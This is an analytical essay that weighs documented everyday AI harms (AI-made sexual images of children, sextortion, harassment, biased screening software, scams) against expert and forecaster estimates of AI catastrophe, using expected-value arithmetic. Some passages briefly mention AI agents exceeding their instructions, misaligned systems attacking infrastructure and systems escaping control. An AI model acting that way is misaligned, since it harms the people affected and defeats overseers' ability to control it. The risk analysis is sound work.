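The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and has them removed, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The increase is too large to be explained by more searching, and it fits the arrival of better video models. But the figure counts only videos that analysts found, and it doesn't measure how many real children they depict, since one child may appear in many videos or no video may show an identifiable child.

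In the United States, technology companies must report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The Center received 67,000 reports connected to generative AI in 2024 and more than 1 million in 2025. According to Bloomberg, Amazon filed the great majority of the 2025 reports after it scanned data it had gathered to train its models. Those reports mostly record existing images found in that data, not images made by AI, so most of the increase does not come from new abuse.

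| Source | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised images by Grok on X, 11 days | About 3 million |
| Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women by Grok on X, 9 days | At least 1.8 million |
| UNICEF Innocenti | Children in nine countries with AI-made sexual images of them, one year | 1.1 million |
| Umbach and colleagues | Adults in ten countries who report being victims of fake sexual imagery | 2.2% |
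| Internet Watch Foundation | AI-made abuse videos found in 2025 | 3,440 |
| National Center for Missing and Exploited Children | Reports connected to AI in 2025 | More than 1 million |

Counts based on victims' complaints would be far too low. In Disrupting Harm, children reported fewer than 1 percent of cases of online sexual abuse to the police, a social worker or a helpline, and in 41 percent of cases they told nobody. A quarter of those who told nobody did not know where to go or whom to tell.

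### What the images do to victims

UNICEF Innocenti found that children who had suffered online sexual abuse were four times as likely as others to have suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and four times as likely to harm themselves. Their reported anxiety was about 11 percentage points higher. These differences do not measure the effect of AI images. The comparison covered seven forms of abuse, such as unwanted sexual messages, blackmail and the sharing of private pictures, but left out AI images because the earlier interviews had not asked about them.

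The comparison also cannot separate cause from effect. Abuse harms children's mental health, and abusers may also target children who are already isolated or depressed. Both are probably true, so abuse would account for only part of the fourfold difference.

The evidence that fake images do similar damage to real ones comes mostly from interviews. Young people described shame, bullying and a lasting fear that an image would resurface, even when it was fake. One woman from Brazil, whose pictures were real, searched social media every week for years to see whether they had appeared. A classmate who sees a convincing fake may not know or care that it is fake, so the social consequences are plausibly similar. The permanence of such images adds to the harm, which irreversibility weighting takes into account.

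The worst outcome is suicide after sexual extortion, in which someone threatens to publish intimate images unless the victim pays or sends more images. Between October 2021 and March 2023, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations received more than 13,000 reports of minors in the United States being sexually extorted for money. They identified at least 12,600 victims, mostly boys, and at least 20 suicides, or about one death for every 630 known victims. This ratio does not apply to victims who never came forward, because a case is far more likely to reach the police if the victim dies.

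Most of those extortionists used real pictures that the boys had sent them, but AI removes the need for a real picture. In February 2025 a sixteen-year-old in Kentucky killed himself after extortionists sent him an AI-generated nude of himself and demanded 3,000 dollars, according to his parents. UNICEF Innocenti estimates that in one year, 1.2 million children in the nine countries it studied were threatened with having sexual images of them shared. It did not ask how many of the threats involved fakes, so AI's role in this most dangerous form of image abuse is unknown.

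### Harassment

Harassment affects more people than image abuse. *The State of Online Harassment* (Pew Research Center, 2021) found that 41 percent of US adults had experienced it online, and a quarter had experienced at least one of the more severe forms, such as stalking, physical threats, sexual harassment or a sustained campaign. A quarter of US adults is roughly 65 million people. Pew asked about lifetime experience, so this figure can't be used directly as a yearly total.

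Pew did its survey in September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, so the 65 million is close to a baseline without generative AI. The share who had experienced severe harassment had already risen from 15 percent in 2014 to 18 percent in 2017 and 25 percent in 2020, so a similar rise since then would not show that AI was the cause.

UNICEF Innocenti estimates that 15 million children in 21 countries received unwanted sexual images within a year. It also estimates that 9 million were pressed for sexual conversation or pictures. Interviewers did not ask whether the sender had used AI. The data for 12 of the countries date mostly from 2020 and 2021, when few harassers could have used AI.

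AI Forensics cites a UNESCO figure that 58 percent of women worldwide have experienced "technology-facilitated gender-based violence". The category includes abuse through any digital technology, so the figure doesn't measure AI-related abuse specifically.

A survey could ask people directly whether AI was used to harass them, as UNICEF did about images, but the answers would be less reliable. A girl who sees a nude picture of herself that nobody took knows it is fake, whereas someone who receives two hundred hostile messages cannot easily tell whether a crowd, one person or a language model wrote them. If AI played a decisive part in even 1 percent of severe cases, that would be about 650,000 US adults, though no study supports this or any other percentage.

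Some of the harassment due to AI is also image abuse. For example, men publicly harassed women with altered pictures of them, which they requested from Grok in replies to the women's posts. Adding separate totals for harassment and image abuse would count those women twice.

### Discrimination

A prejudiced recruiter harms the applicants he reviews, but another recruiter may judge them fairly. When thousands of employers use the same software, an applicant it underrates is underrated by all of them. As an invented example, suppose a screening system's rejection rate for qualified applicants is 2 percentage points higher for one group than for others, and qualified applicants from that group submit 5 million applications a year. The system would cause 100,000 extra rejections a year. No applicant could detect this from her own case, and an employer with 50 qualified applicants from the group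 would expect to wrongly reject only one more.

The best-documented case comes from US health care, where hospitals used commercial software to pick out patients with complex needs for an extra-care programme. Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, studied the software using a large hospital's records. It predicted how much each patient would cost, assuming that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software scored Black patients as healthier than they were.

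Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that an unbiased rule would have raised the share of Black patients among those the software selected automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The software did not use race as an input, so removing race from the data would not have solved the problem. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed what the software predicted, the measured bias fell by 84 percent.

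The size of the harm is harder to establish. By industry estimates, software of this type scores about 200 million Americans a year, but most of them would not have qualified for extra care under any rule. The study also did not measure how much sicker the excluded patients became. It is uncertain how much of the harm is due to AI, because without the software doctors would have chosen the patients, and they might have been more or less fair.

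Employers have begun to use general-purpose language models to assess applicants. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang, Lin and Tai (2025) asked five such models to score about 361,000 invented CVs with randomly assigned names. When experience and education were similar, the models favoured women and gave Black men lower scores. The researchers estimate that these gaps could change an applicant's chance of getting the job by 1 to 3 percentage points. Because this was an experiment, it doesn't show how many people lost a job. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may have different biases.

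The Dutch childcare-benefits affair shows how much one applicant can lose. Between 2005 and 2019, the tax authority wrongly accused an estimated 26,000 parents of fraud, often over small errors in their forms, and ordered many to repay tens of thousands of euros. Families lost homes and jobs, and the authorities took more than a thousand children of affected parents into care. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the software that, from 2013, helped select families for inspection. The software learned from past cases and treated the lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of higher risk.

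The software accounts for only part of this harm. Officials had begun making the accusations before it existed, and they applied a rule that required full repayment even after minor mistakes. The software influenced which families they examined, which made the harm fall more heavily on immigrants. Not all 26,000 cases can be attributed to AI, but there is no count of the families officials would have left alone without the software.

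Of these systems, only the language models in the hiring experiment were general-purpose AI. The hospital software and the Dutch risk model, the two cases with documented victims, were simpler systems that each did one job, and neither would count as a frontier model. The evidence on general-purpose models comes from experiments. Newer systems may be fairer, but employers and researchers have probably also had too little time to trace the effects on real applicants.

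### Why incident databases cannot give totals

Several organisations keep public lists of harm from AI, but these record far fewer cases than surveys estimate, so their totals don't show the full extent of the harm. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, has used language models to collect more than 17,000 incidents from the news. The AI Incident Database, which relies on submissions from the public, has more than 1,600 reports. UNICEF's estimate of the number of children affected by AI images in nine countries alone is about 65 times the number of incidents on the OECD's list.

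One reason is that an incident can be any size. The OECD's entry on the Grok episode, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), is a single record covering about 3 million images. A chatbot's false claim about one politician would also be one record. The Grok entry's AI-written summary describes all 3 million images as non-consensual, although the Center for Countering Digital Hate had not established that.

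Another reason is that journalists and volunteers notice some harms more than others. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of AI nudification on the forum 4chan, explains that earlier research overlooked targets who are not famous because their images are scattered, circulate less and attract little public attention. A fake nude of a schoolgirl in Colombia may reach nobody outside her class, while one of Taylor Swift makes the news in dozens of countries.

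Discrimination is especially likely to be missing from incident databases because it seldom happens as a single event. If a hiring model rejects 2 percent too many applicants from one group, for example, a journalist has no particular day or victim to write about. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) analysed 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar repository. Both define an incident as a single event, so they rarely include harm that builds up over months or years. The researchers warn that reporting bias may disguise how common each harm is.

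The severity recorded for each incident is not reliable either. Where a report did not establish whether harm had occurred, Li and colleagues assumed the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as though the advice had been wrong. This assumption is reasonable for classifying types of harm, but it would inflate an estimate of total harm. The databases are more useful for identifying who gets hurt. In most of the 499 incidents, the victim had not used the AI system, so a company that reviewed only its users' complaints would miss most victims.

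Social media provides a larger sample with different faults. Rowe and colleagues used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 575,000 about harm from AI. In a check of 100 posts, 30 percent of those marked as harm were marked wrongly. Applying that rate to all 575,000 would leave about 400,000, and many of those express fear of AI without describing an injury. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and more often American than the general population, whereas most victims of intimate-image abuse are women. The posts can reveal a new kind of harm months before a survey could, but their number depends on both how often a harm happens and how much people talk about it.

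## Estimates of how likely and how large an AI catastrophe is

Because no AI catastrophe has happened, researchers estimate its probability by asking people for their judgment. Their estimates for the period to 2030 range from about 1 in 10,000 to more than 1 in 5, and much of that gap arises because respondents had different disasters in mind.

### How the Delphi study worked

The most detailed estimates come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and may then change their own answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a well-known expert to sway the others, and repeating the survey clears up disagreements that come only from misreading a definition. In total, 214 experts completed all three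 rounds, which took place in September, October and November 2025.

The experts rated the 24 risk categories of the AI Risk Repository. Each expert rated only the categories in which they reported expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each category. About 120 listed expertise in dangerous capabilities, 93 in fraud and scams, and 58 in toxic content.

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. One expert on discrimination, for example, put 70 points on "substantial" harm, 30 on "severe" and none on "catastrophic". The experts did this for a business-as-usual scenario, in which organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and a pragmatic-mitigations scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues kept both descriptions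 short, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

The scale defines each level separately for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to noticeable bias |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination |
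| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Systemic oppression at global scale |

MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level that applied when a risk could cause several kinds of harm. A risk therefore counts as catastrophic if it passes the threshold for any one of the ten kinds, including thresholds without a number, such as the global collapse of democracy.

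### What the panel estimated

Under business as usual, the experts gave dangerous capabilities the highest probability of catastrophic harm by 2030, at 21.5 percent. This category covers AI systems with abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm, whether through misuse, an accident or a system that pursues goals of its own. Weapons and cyberattacks, where people deliberately use AI to attack others, followed at 21.0 percent. The experts put power centralisation at 18.0 percent, competition between developers at 16.6 percent and false information at 12.8 percent. They gave 18 of the 24 risks a probability of at least 10 percent.

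The 95 percent interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9 to 26.4 percent. It indicates how much the average might change with a different set of similar experts. It doesn't measure how close the average is to the true probability, because a bias that most experts share would shift the whole interval.

Pragmatic mitigations lowered the estimates for every risk. The estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks each fell to 12 percent, and the estimate for competition between developers fell to 7 percent. Environmental harm (12 percent), inequality and unemployment (11 percent) and power centralisation (11 percent) also stayed above 10 percent, and no estimate fell below 5 percent. Experts who commented on power centralisation and inequality doubted that technical fixes would help much, because the companies that build AI are also well placed to capture its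 benefits.

These probabilities can't be added up. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent. If they always occurred together, it would be 10 percent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability and warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. They also acknowledge that the categories overlap. For example, a terrorist who used a model to make a pathogen would fit both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

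The study's ranking by average severity is even less useful for this comparison, because expected harm depends heavily on the size of the largest losses, which the averages reflect poorly. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* numbers the severity levels from 1 to 5 and weights each number by its probability. The top three risks all scored 3.49, but the discrimination expert who gave no points to catastrophe would have scored discrimination 3.3 by the same calculation. Moving from severe to catastrophic adds one point, the same as moving from negligible to minor, though it can mean hundreds of millions more deaths.

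### What the experts said about everyday harms

Saeri and colleagues tabulate exact probabilities for the five risks with the highest average severity, none of which is an everyday harm. They show most of the others in charts. They report that every risk, including fraud and scams, toxic content and discrimination, kept at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe even with mitigations. The fraud category also includes blackmail and humiliating sexual images, so its rating covers more than scams.

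One expert wrote that AI financial scams "already exceed the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year". The threshold on the scale is $100 billion, which the researchers raised from $10 billion after a pilot test, and this expert evidently spread it over five years. The claim is plausible on that reading, since the range of $19 to $53 billion a year for AI-linked scams comes to between $95 and $265 billion over five years. An expert who reads the threshold this way should give fraud a probability near 100 percent, while one who pictures a single $100 billion fraud should give it a probability near zero, so an average of their answers would represent neither view.

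The comments on discrimination show the same split. One expert expected its economic cost to exceed 2 billion dollars a year and doubted that modest measures could keep it below 20 billion. The expert who divided 100 points between substantial and severe harm was thinking of whole groups losing access to jobs, housing or health care. A third asked whether to count all the harm from a biased system or only the share attributable to AI, which each expert had to decide individually. The example was a formula for estimating kidney function that performs worse for some groups of patients and so delays their transplants. If the realistic alternative is an expensive test that those patients can't get, the formula may be responsible for fewer of the resulting deaths.

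One expert thought toxic content was unlikely to cause a catastrophe within five years unless institutions were already collapsing for other reasons. Another pointed out that such content had already led to deaths.

The scale fits some everyday harms poorly because it has no column for psychological injury. An expert would have to classify AI-made sexual images of 1.1 million children under toxic content, rights or privacy, and any resulting depression or self-harm would have no obvious place unless it caused physical injury.

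### How much weight the panel's figures can bear

Saeri and colleagues list several reasons why the estimates could be too high. The experts specialise in AI risk and have no record as forecasters. Some volunteered through a public form, and people who are worried about AI are more likely to volunteer. Of the 826 experts the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey. Each person rated the risks they work on, which may be the ones that worry them most. Most were in universities or other research organisations, and only nine worked at a frontier AI company.

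The published figures are means, which a few very high answers can raise. If nine experts put a catastrophe at 1 percent and a tenth puts it at 90 percent, the mean is 9.9 percent and the median is 1 percent. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about how much probability to give the catastrophic level, especially for dangerous capabilities, misalignment and power centralisation, so the means for these risks may not reflect a typical expert's answer.

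Saeri and colleagues defend the panel's judgments as consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is weak support, because a factor of ten would make a platform estimate of about 2 percent consistent with the panel's 21 percent. The platform question they cite is also about a different outcome, whether AI will cause a thousand deaths or 200 billion dollars in losses.

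The panel is worth taking seriously despite these objections, because specialists may see dangers that outsiders miss. Guessing what a terrorist could do with a model, for example, requires knowing what the model could do in a laboratory. But the 21 percent is best read as showing how worried specialists are about a very broad class of outcomes.

### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasters have produced much lower figures. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics between June and October 2022. According to Hadshar's account, written with the Institute, 89 were experts and 80 were "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions. They went through four stages of discussion, and the organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

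Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent for an AI catastrophe by 2030, at a threshold of about 800 million deaths. These estimates range from less than a two-thousandth to about a sixtieth of the Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities. They also cite a tournament estimate of roughly 3 percent for human extinction from AI this century. Extinction is far worse than either threshold, but this estimate covers a period about ten times as long.

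The difference in threshold could explain the whole gap. In many kinds of disaster, such as earthquakes, each tenfold increase in size reduces the frequency by a roughly constant factor. Going from 1 million to 800 million deaths takes almost three tenfold increases. If each one made a catastrophe about four times less likely, a 21.5 percent chance of passing the lower threshold would imply a 0.35 percent chance of passing the higher one. To reach 0.01 percent, each would have to make it about fourteen times less likely. Neither factor is absurd, so someone could hold both estimates without contradiction.

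Other differences complicate this calculation. The Delphi figure includes events that meet the threshold through financial damage or lost rights but kill few people, so it is higher than a figure for deaths alone would be. The tournament was held before ChatGPT's release, and some participants might give higher estimates today. The tournament's forecasts should also have been higher because they covered about eight years, compared with five in the Delphi study.

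Even within the Delphi scale, the thresholds for deaths and financial losses don't match. At the US government's value of 14.2 million dollars per statistical life, the catastrophic threshold of a million deaths is equivalent to 14.2 trillion dollars, or 142 times the financial threshold of 100 billion dollars. A cyberattack that cost 100 billion dollars and killed nobody would count as catastrophic, while an epidemic that killed 900,000 people would count as severe unless its economic damage pushed it up a level. One expert compared cyberattacks to earthquakes in places that know how to rebuild, and expected catastrophic-level losses from which societies would mostly recover. A government that reads "21 percent chance of catastrophe" could easily picture something much worse than the scale requires.

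### Why experts and superforecasters disagree

Different thresholds can't explain disagreements between people who answered the same question. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the tournament's experts and superforecasters did not converge, despite hopes that discussion and cash prizes would bring them together. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. The first estimate is about 170 times the second. Everyone in the concerned group was a domain expert, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters.

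Saeri and colleagues accept that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. One explanation is selection. People who believe that AI could kill everyone have a strong reason to work on AI risk, so they will make up a larger share of specialists than of the general population. But selection doesn't show which group is right, since people also become concerned because they have studied the evidence.

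A second explanation is that the two groups reason differently. Superforecasters built their records on questions that resolve within a few years, where a good first step is to ask how often such things have happened before. For an event that has never happened, this leads to a low estimate. Specialists are more likely to start from a mechanism, such as a model that helps a novice make a virus, and ask what would stop it. Forecasters who start from past frequencies may react too slowly to a new technology, while those who start from a mechanism may overlook a step at which most real plots would fail.

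The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters and experts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that they had done about equally well overall. This weakens the case for trusting superforecasters' lower estimates on the grounds that they predict better. It also gives little support to the experts' higher estimates, because skill at forecasting the next three years may not carry over to unprecedented events.

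### Why there is no base rate

Forecasters of earthquakes or plane crashes can begin with a count of past events. For events that have never happened, such as an AI catastrophe, the standard methods give answers that depend on arbitrary choices. Laplace's rule of succession, for example, puts the chance of at least one event in the next five years at 5/(*n* + 6) after *n* years without one. If the count starts in 1956, when researchers founded the field of AI, *n* is 70 and the chance is about 7 percent. If it starts with the spread of chatbots about four years ago, the chance is 50 percent. The rule does not determine which starting date is correct, and AI systems in 1956 could not have caused a catastrophe.

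Forecasters can use records of related events, such as past pandemics, laboratory accidents and cyberattacks, to help estimate the risk that exists without AI. These records can't show how much risk AI adds, which is what matters here. Saeri and colleagues similarly distinguish risks such as cybercrime, where past cases can partly anchor an estimate, from risks such as misalignment, where experts have no such cases.

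### What new capabilities and incidents can show

The Delphi panel finished in November 2025, so its figures do not reflect the models and incidents of 2026. Several panellists based their estimates on the pace of progress. One expected that by 2030 models would reliably complete software tasks that take a skilled person 40 to 80 hours, and thought this would let a misaligned system carry out sustained attacks on critical infrastructure. If models reach that point earlier, this expert's reasoning implies a higher probability by 2030. Another panellist thought a collection of narrow AI systems with conflicting aims was more likely than one powerful system that escaped control, and so gave more weight to moderate losses and less to the extremes. Faster progress on software tasks would change that estimate less.

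A capability test can measure only part of what determines the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups a year try to start a pandemic, that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, and that one success in ten kills more than a million people. The yearly probability of a catastrophe is then about 1 in 10,000. If a laboratory trial showed that a new model made success ten times as likely, the probability would rise to about 1 in 1,000. Only the factor of ten would be measured. The number of groups, their chance of success without AI, and the share of successes that kill more than a million people would still be guesses, and an error in any of them would make the result wrong by the same factor.

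Incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions show that such failures can happen outside a laboratory. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe from them requires an assumption about how quickly incidents become rarer as they get larger. Suppose a thousand AI incidents a year each cost at least a million dollars. Going from a million dollars to 100 billion takes five tenfold increases in cost. If each increase made incidents four times rarer, there would be about one 100-billion-dollar disaster a year, which has not happened. If each made them fourteen times rarer, there would be one in about 540 years. A year without a disaster therefore rules out the most alarming assumptions but leaves a wide range of others possible.

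Evidence of this kind would be more useful if people said in advance how they would react to it. The 22 participants in the Institute's collaboration tried to do this by looking for "cruxes", questions that will resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of existential risk the most. If sceptics have said that a given result would raise their estimate tenfold, others can learn something from that result. Without such a commitment, each side can read the same incident as confirming what it already believed.

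### The estimates side by side

The figures below answer different questions, so the table gives the horizon and threshold for each.

| Outcome | Probability | Horizon | Threshold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities, business as usual | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | Late 2025 to 2030 | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion, or an intangible equivalent | Saeri and colleagues |
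| Catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks, business as usual | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | Late 2025 to 2030 | Same | Saeri and colleagues |
| Catastrophic harm from either of these, rated separately, with pragmatic mitigations | 12% each | Late 2025 to 2030 | Same | Saeri and colleagues |
| Catastrophic harm from any given risk of the 24, with pragmatic mitigations | At least 5% | Late 2025 to 2030 | Same | Saeri and colleagues |
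| AI catastrophe | 0.01–0.35% | 2022 to 2030 | About 800 million deaths | Forecasting tournaments, cited by Saeri and colleagues |
| Human extinction from AI | About 3% | This century | Extinction | Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, cited by Saeri and colleagues |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, concerned group | 20% | To 2100 | Existential catastrophe | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, sceptical group | 0.12% | To 2100 | Existential catastrophe | Forecasting Research Institute |

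## Comparing the two by expected value

Let *H* be the yearly loss from an everyday harm, *p* the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given year, and *L* the loss if it does. The catastrophe's expected harm is *p* × *L* a year, so the everyday harm is larger when *H* exceeds *p* × *L*. The two are equal when *L* is *H* / *p*. For example, an everyday harm that costs $10 billion a year has the same expected harm as a 1 percent yearly chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion.

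*H* below counts only AI-linked scams, at $19 to $53 billion a year, because scams are the only everyday harm with a usable dollar total. Image abuse, harassment and discrimination would add to it, but nobody has estimated their cost in dollars.

### The break-even size

The Delphi panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities at 21.5 percent over five years. If the chance is the same every year, that is about 4.7 percent a year, because a 95.3 percent chance of avoiding it each year gives a 78.5 percent chance of avoiding it for all five. Dividing $19 billion and $53 billion by 4.7 percent gives a break-even size of about $0.4 to $1.1 trillion.

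That range lies between the expected harms of catastrophes at two of the panel's thresholds. A catastrophe that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would have an expected harm of $4.7 billion a year, a quarter of the lowest estimate for scams. If each death counts as $10 million, one that killed a million people would have an expected harm of about $470 billion a year, or 9 to 25 times the harm from scams. The economist Charles Jones says US agencies commonly use a value of about that size per death, and he builds on it in his paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025).

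The panel's average does not show how many experts were thinking of deaths and how many of financial losses. But catastrophe has the higher expected harm even if few of the disasters they imagined were deadly. Suppose that some catastrophes kill a million people and the rest cost $100 billion. If scams cost $19 billion, catastrophe and scams have equal expected harm when 3 percent of catastrophes are the deadly kind. That share rises to 10 percent if scams cost $53 billion.

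With mitigations, a catastrophe would have to be larger to match the scams in expected cost. The panel's 12 percent estimate for that scenario is about 2.5 percent a year, which works out to a break-even cost of between $0.75 and $2.1 trillion.

### Lower probabilities and lower values of life

The tournament forecasts that Saeri and colleagues cite are much lower, at 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, but they are for a disaster that kills about 800 million people. Multiplying the probabilities by that death toll gives 80,000 to 2.8 million expected deaths. Over the roughly eight years the forecasts covered, this comes to 10,000 to 350,000 deaths a year, or $100 billion to $3.5 trillion at $10 million per death. Even the lowest forecast therefore makes catastrophe the larger expected harm. That forecast's probability is about two thousand times lower than the panel's, but its death toll is 800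 times higher than the panel's threshold.

The $10 million value of a life is based on what Americans will pay for safety, but most victims of a global catastrophe would live in poorer countries. If the value of a life is proportional to income, and the average person in the world earns about a sixth of what an American does, the worldwide average is about $1.7 million per life. The lowest tournament forecast then implies an expected loss of $17 billion a year, slightly less than the lowest estimate for scams.

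Many people would object to counting a death in Malawi for less than a death in Ohio. The alternative is to give every life the same value. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article on whether a court could halt a physics experiment that might destroy the Earth, does this by multiplying $5 million by the world's population. At $5 million a life, the lowest tournament forecast comes to $50 billion a year, near the top of the range for scams (arithmetic).

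The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner used a much lower value, $50,000 per life, for a planet-ending accident at a particle accelerator, because he thought the value should be lower when the risk is so small. At that value, even the highest tournament forecast amounts to an expected loss of only $17.5 billion a year. *The Black Hole Case* rejects the adjustment on the grounds that a life is worth the same however likely it is to end. The adjustment would also fit AI poorly, because the highest tournament forecast gives the average person a yearly chance of dying of about 1 in 23,000 (arithmetic), not far from the risks of around 1 in 10,000 that researchers use to measure the value of a statistical life.

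| Yearly probability | Loss | Value per death | Expected harm per year (arithmetic) | Compared with scams at $19–53 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, business as usual: 4.7% | $100 billion, no deaths | – | $4.7 billion | Smaller |
| Panel, business as usual: 4.7% | 1 million deaths | $10 million | $470 billion | Larger |
| Panel, business as usual: 4.7% | 1 million deaths | $1.7 million | $80 billion | Larger |
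| Panel, with mitigations: 2.5% | 1 million deaths | $1.7 million | $43 billion | Within the range |
| Tournaments, highest: 0.044% | 800 million deaths | $10 million | $3.5 trillion | Larger |
| Tournaments, highest: 0.044% | 800 million deaths | $50,000 | $17.5 billion | Slightly smaller |
| Tournaments, lowest: 0.00125% | 800 million deaths | $10 million | $100 billion | Larger |
| Tournaments, lowest: 0.00125% | 800 million deaths | $1.7 million | $17 billion | Slightly smaller |

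Scams have the larger expected harm only when the catastrophe kills nobody or when both its probability and the value of a life are assumed to be low. In most other cases, the catastrophe's expected harm is much larger. To match the $470 billion in the second row, everyday harms with no dollar estimate would have to add about $420 billion a year to the highest estimate for scams.

### Heavy-tailed losses

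The thresholds in the table are minimums, so using them understates the expected loss if larger disasters are possible. The size of the error depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. If events ten times as large are more than ten times as rare, each tenfold increase in size adds less expected harm than the one before, and the total is finite. Otherwise, each increase adds at least as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit, so the distribution has an infinite mean.

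For the panel's figure to agree with the tournaments', disasters must become between four and fourteen times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths. The mean number of deaths is infinite if the factor is four and finite if it is fourteen, so either is possible.

Real deaths can't be infinite, because only about 8 billion people are alive. With that cap, the average death toll of disasters that kill more than a million people works out to about 6 million if the factor is fourteen and about 88 million if it is four. The expected harm would rise from $470 billion a year to about $2.8 trillion in the first case and $42 trillion in the second. These are rough illustrations, because nobody knows whether AI disasters would follow such a regular pattern, and some of the panel's 21.5 percent was for events that kill few people.

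Past averages are a poor guide to heavy-tailed losses because the largest events have usually not happened yet. Suppose a hazard costs $10 billion in an ordinary year and $10 trillion in one year out of a hundred. The true average is about $110 billion a year. But a twenty-year record has an 82 percent chance of containing no disaster, in which case its average would be $10 billion. Records of harm from advanced AI cover only a few years.

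Scam losses are skewed too, since a few victims lose far more than the rest. However, millions of people lose money every year, so any large survey will include at least some of the largest losses. These large losses make the estimate less precise, but a survey can still measure them.

Economists ran into the problem of infinite expected values in climate policy. In 2009 Martin Weitzman of Harvard published what he called the "dismal theorem". It assumes that the probability of extreme warming falls only slowly as the warming gets worse, because there is too little evidence to rule out the extremes. It also assumes that an extra dollar becomes more valuable without limit as people approach having nothing. Under these assumptions, the expected value of an extra dollar in the future is infinite, so cost-benefit analysis sets no ceiling on what people should pay today to protect themselves.

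William Nordhaus objected that the theorem holds only under special conditions. He also pointed out that, by the same reasoning, people should pay without limit to remove a tiny chance that an asteroid ends civilisation, and nobody behaves that way. Robert Pindyck argued that the value of an extra dollar must have a ceiling, even for the destitute. With a ceiling, the infinity disappears, and a thin-tailed distribution can justify as much spending as a heavy-tailed one. Weitzman accepted that some bound was needed but thought the answer would then depend heavily on where it was set.

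The critics are right to reject an infinite expected loss, which would make this comparison useless. Any chance of catastrophe above zero would outweigh all the scams ever committed, and asteroids, pandemics and AI would all be infinitely bad, with no way to choose among them. But Weitzman's weaker point still holds. The expected loss can depend mostly on how quickly the probability of the very worst outcomes falls as severity increases, which is the part of the estimate with the least evidence.

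### Lost future generations

Human extinction would also prevent all future lives. Some philosophers argue that this loss is so large that it outweighs everything else. In the best-known version of this argument, Nick Bostrom supposes that a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ future lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save a hundred million lives in expectation.

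Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argue that effects on the far future matter most in today's most important decisions. Their scenarios range from 10¹⁴ future lives, if humanity stays on Earth for as long as a typical mammal species survives, to 10⁴⁵, if digital minds settle the Milky Way. The largest scenario determines the expected number of future lives. A 50 percent chance of no future only halves that number, whereas a 0.01 percent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds at least 10³² lives.

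*The Case for Strong Longtermism* compares mosquito nets against malaria with the best ways of protecting the future. The nets save about one life for every $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, it estimates that spending $250 billion on health systems would lower the risk of extinction over the next century by about 1 in 2.2 million. With 10²⁴ expected future people, this would save an expected 200 million or so lives per $100.

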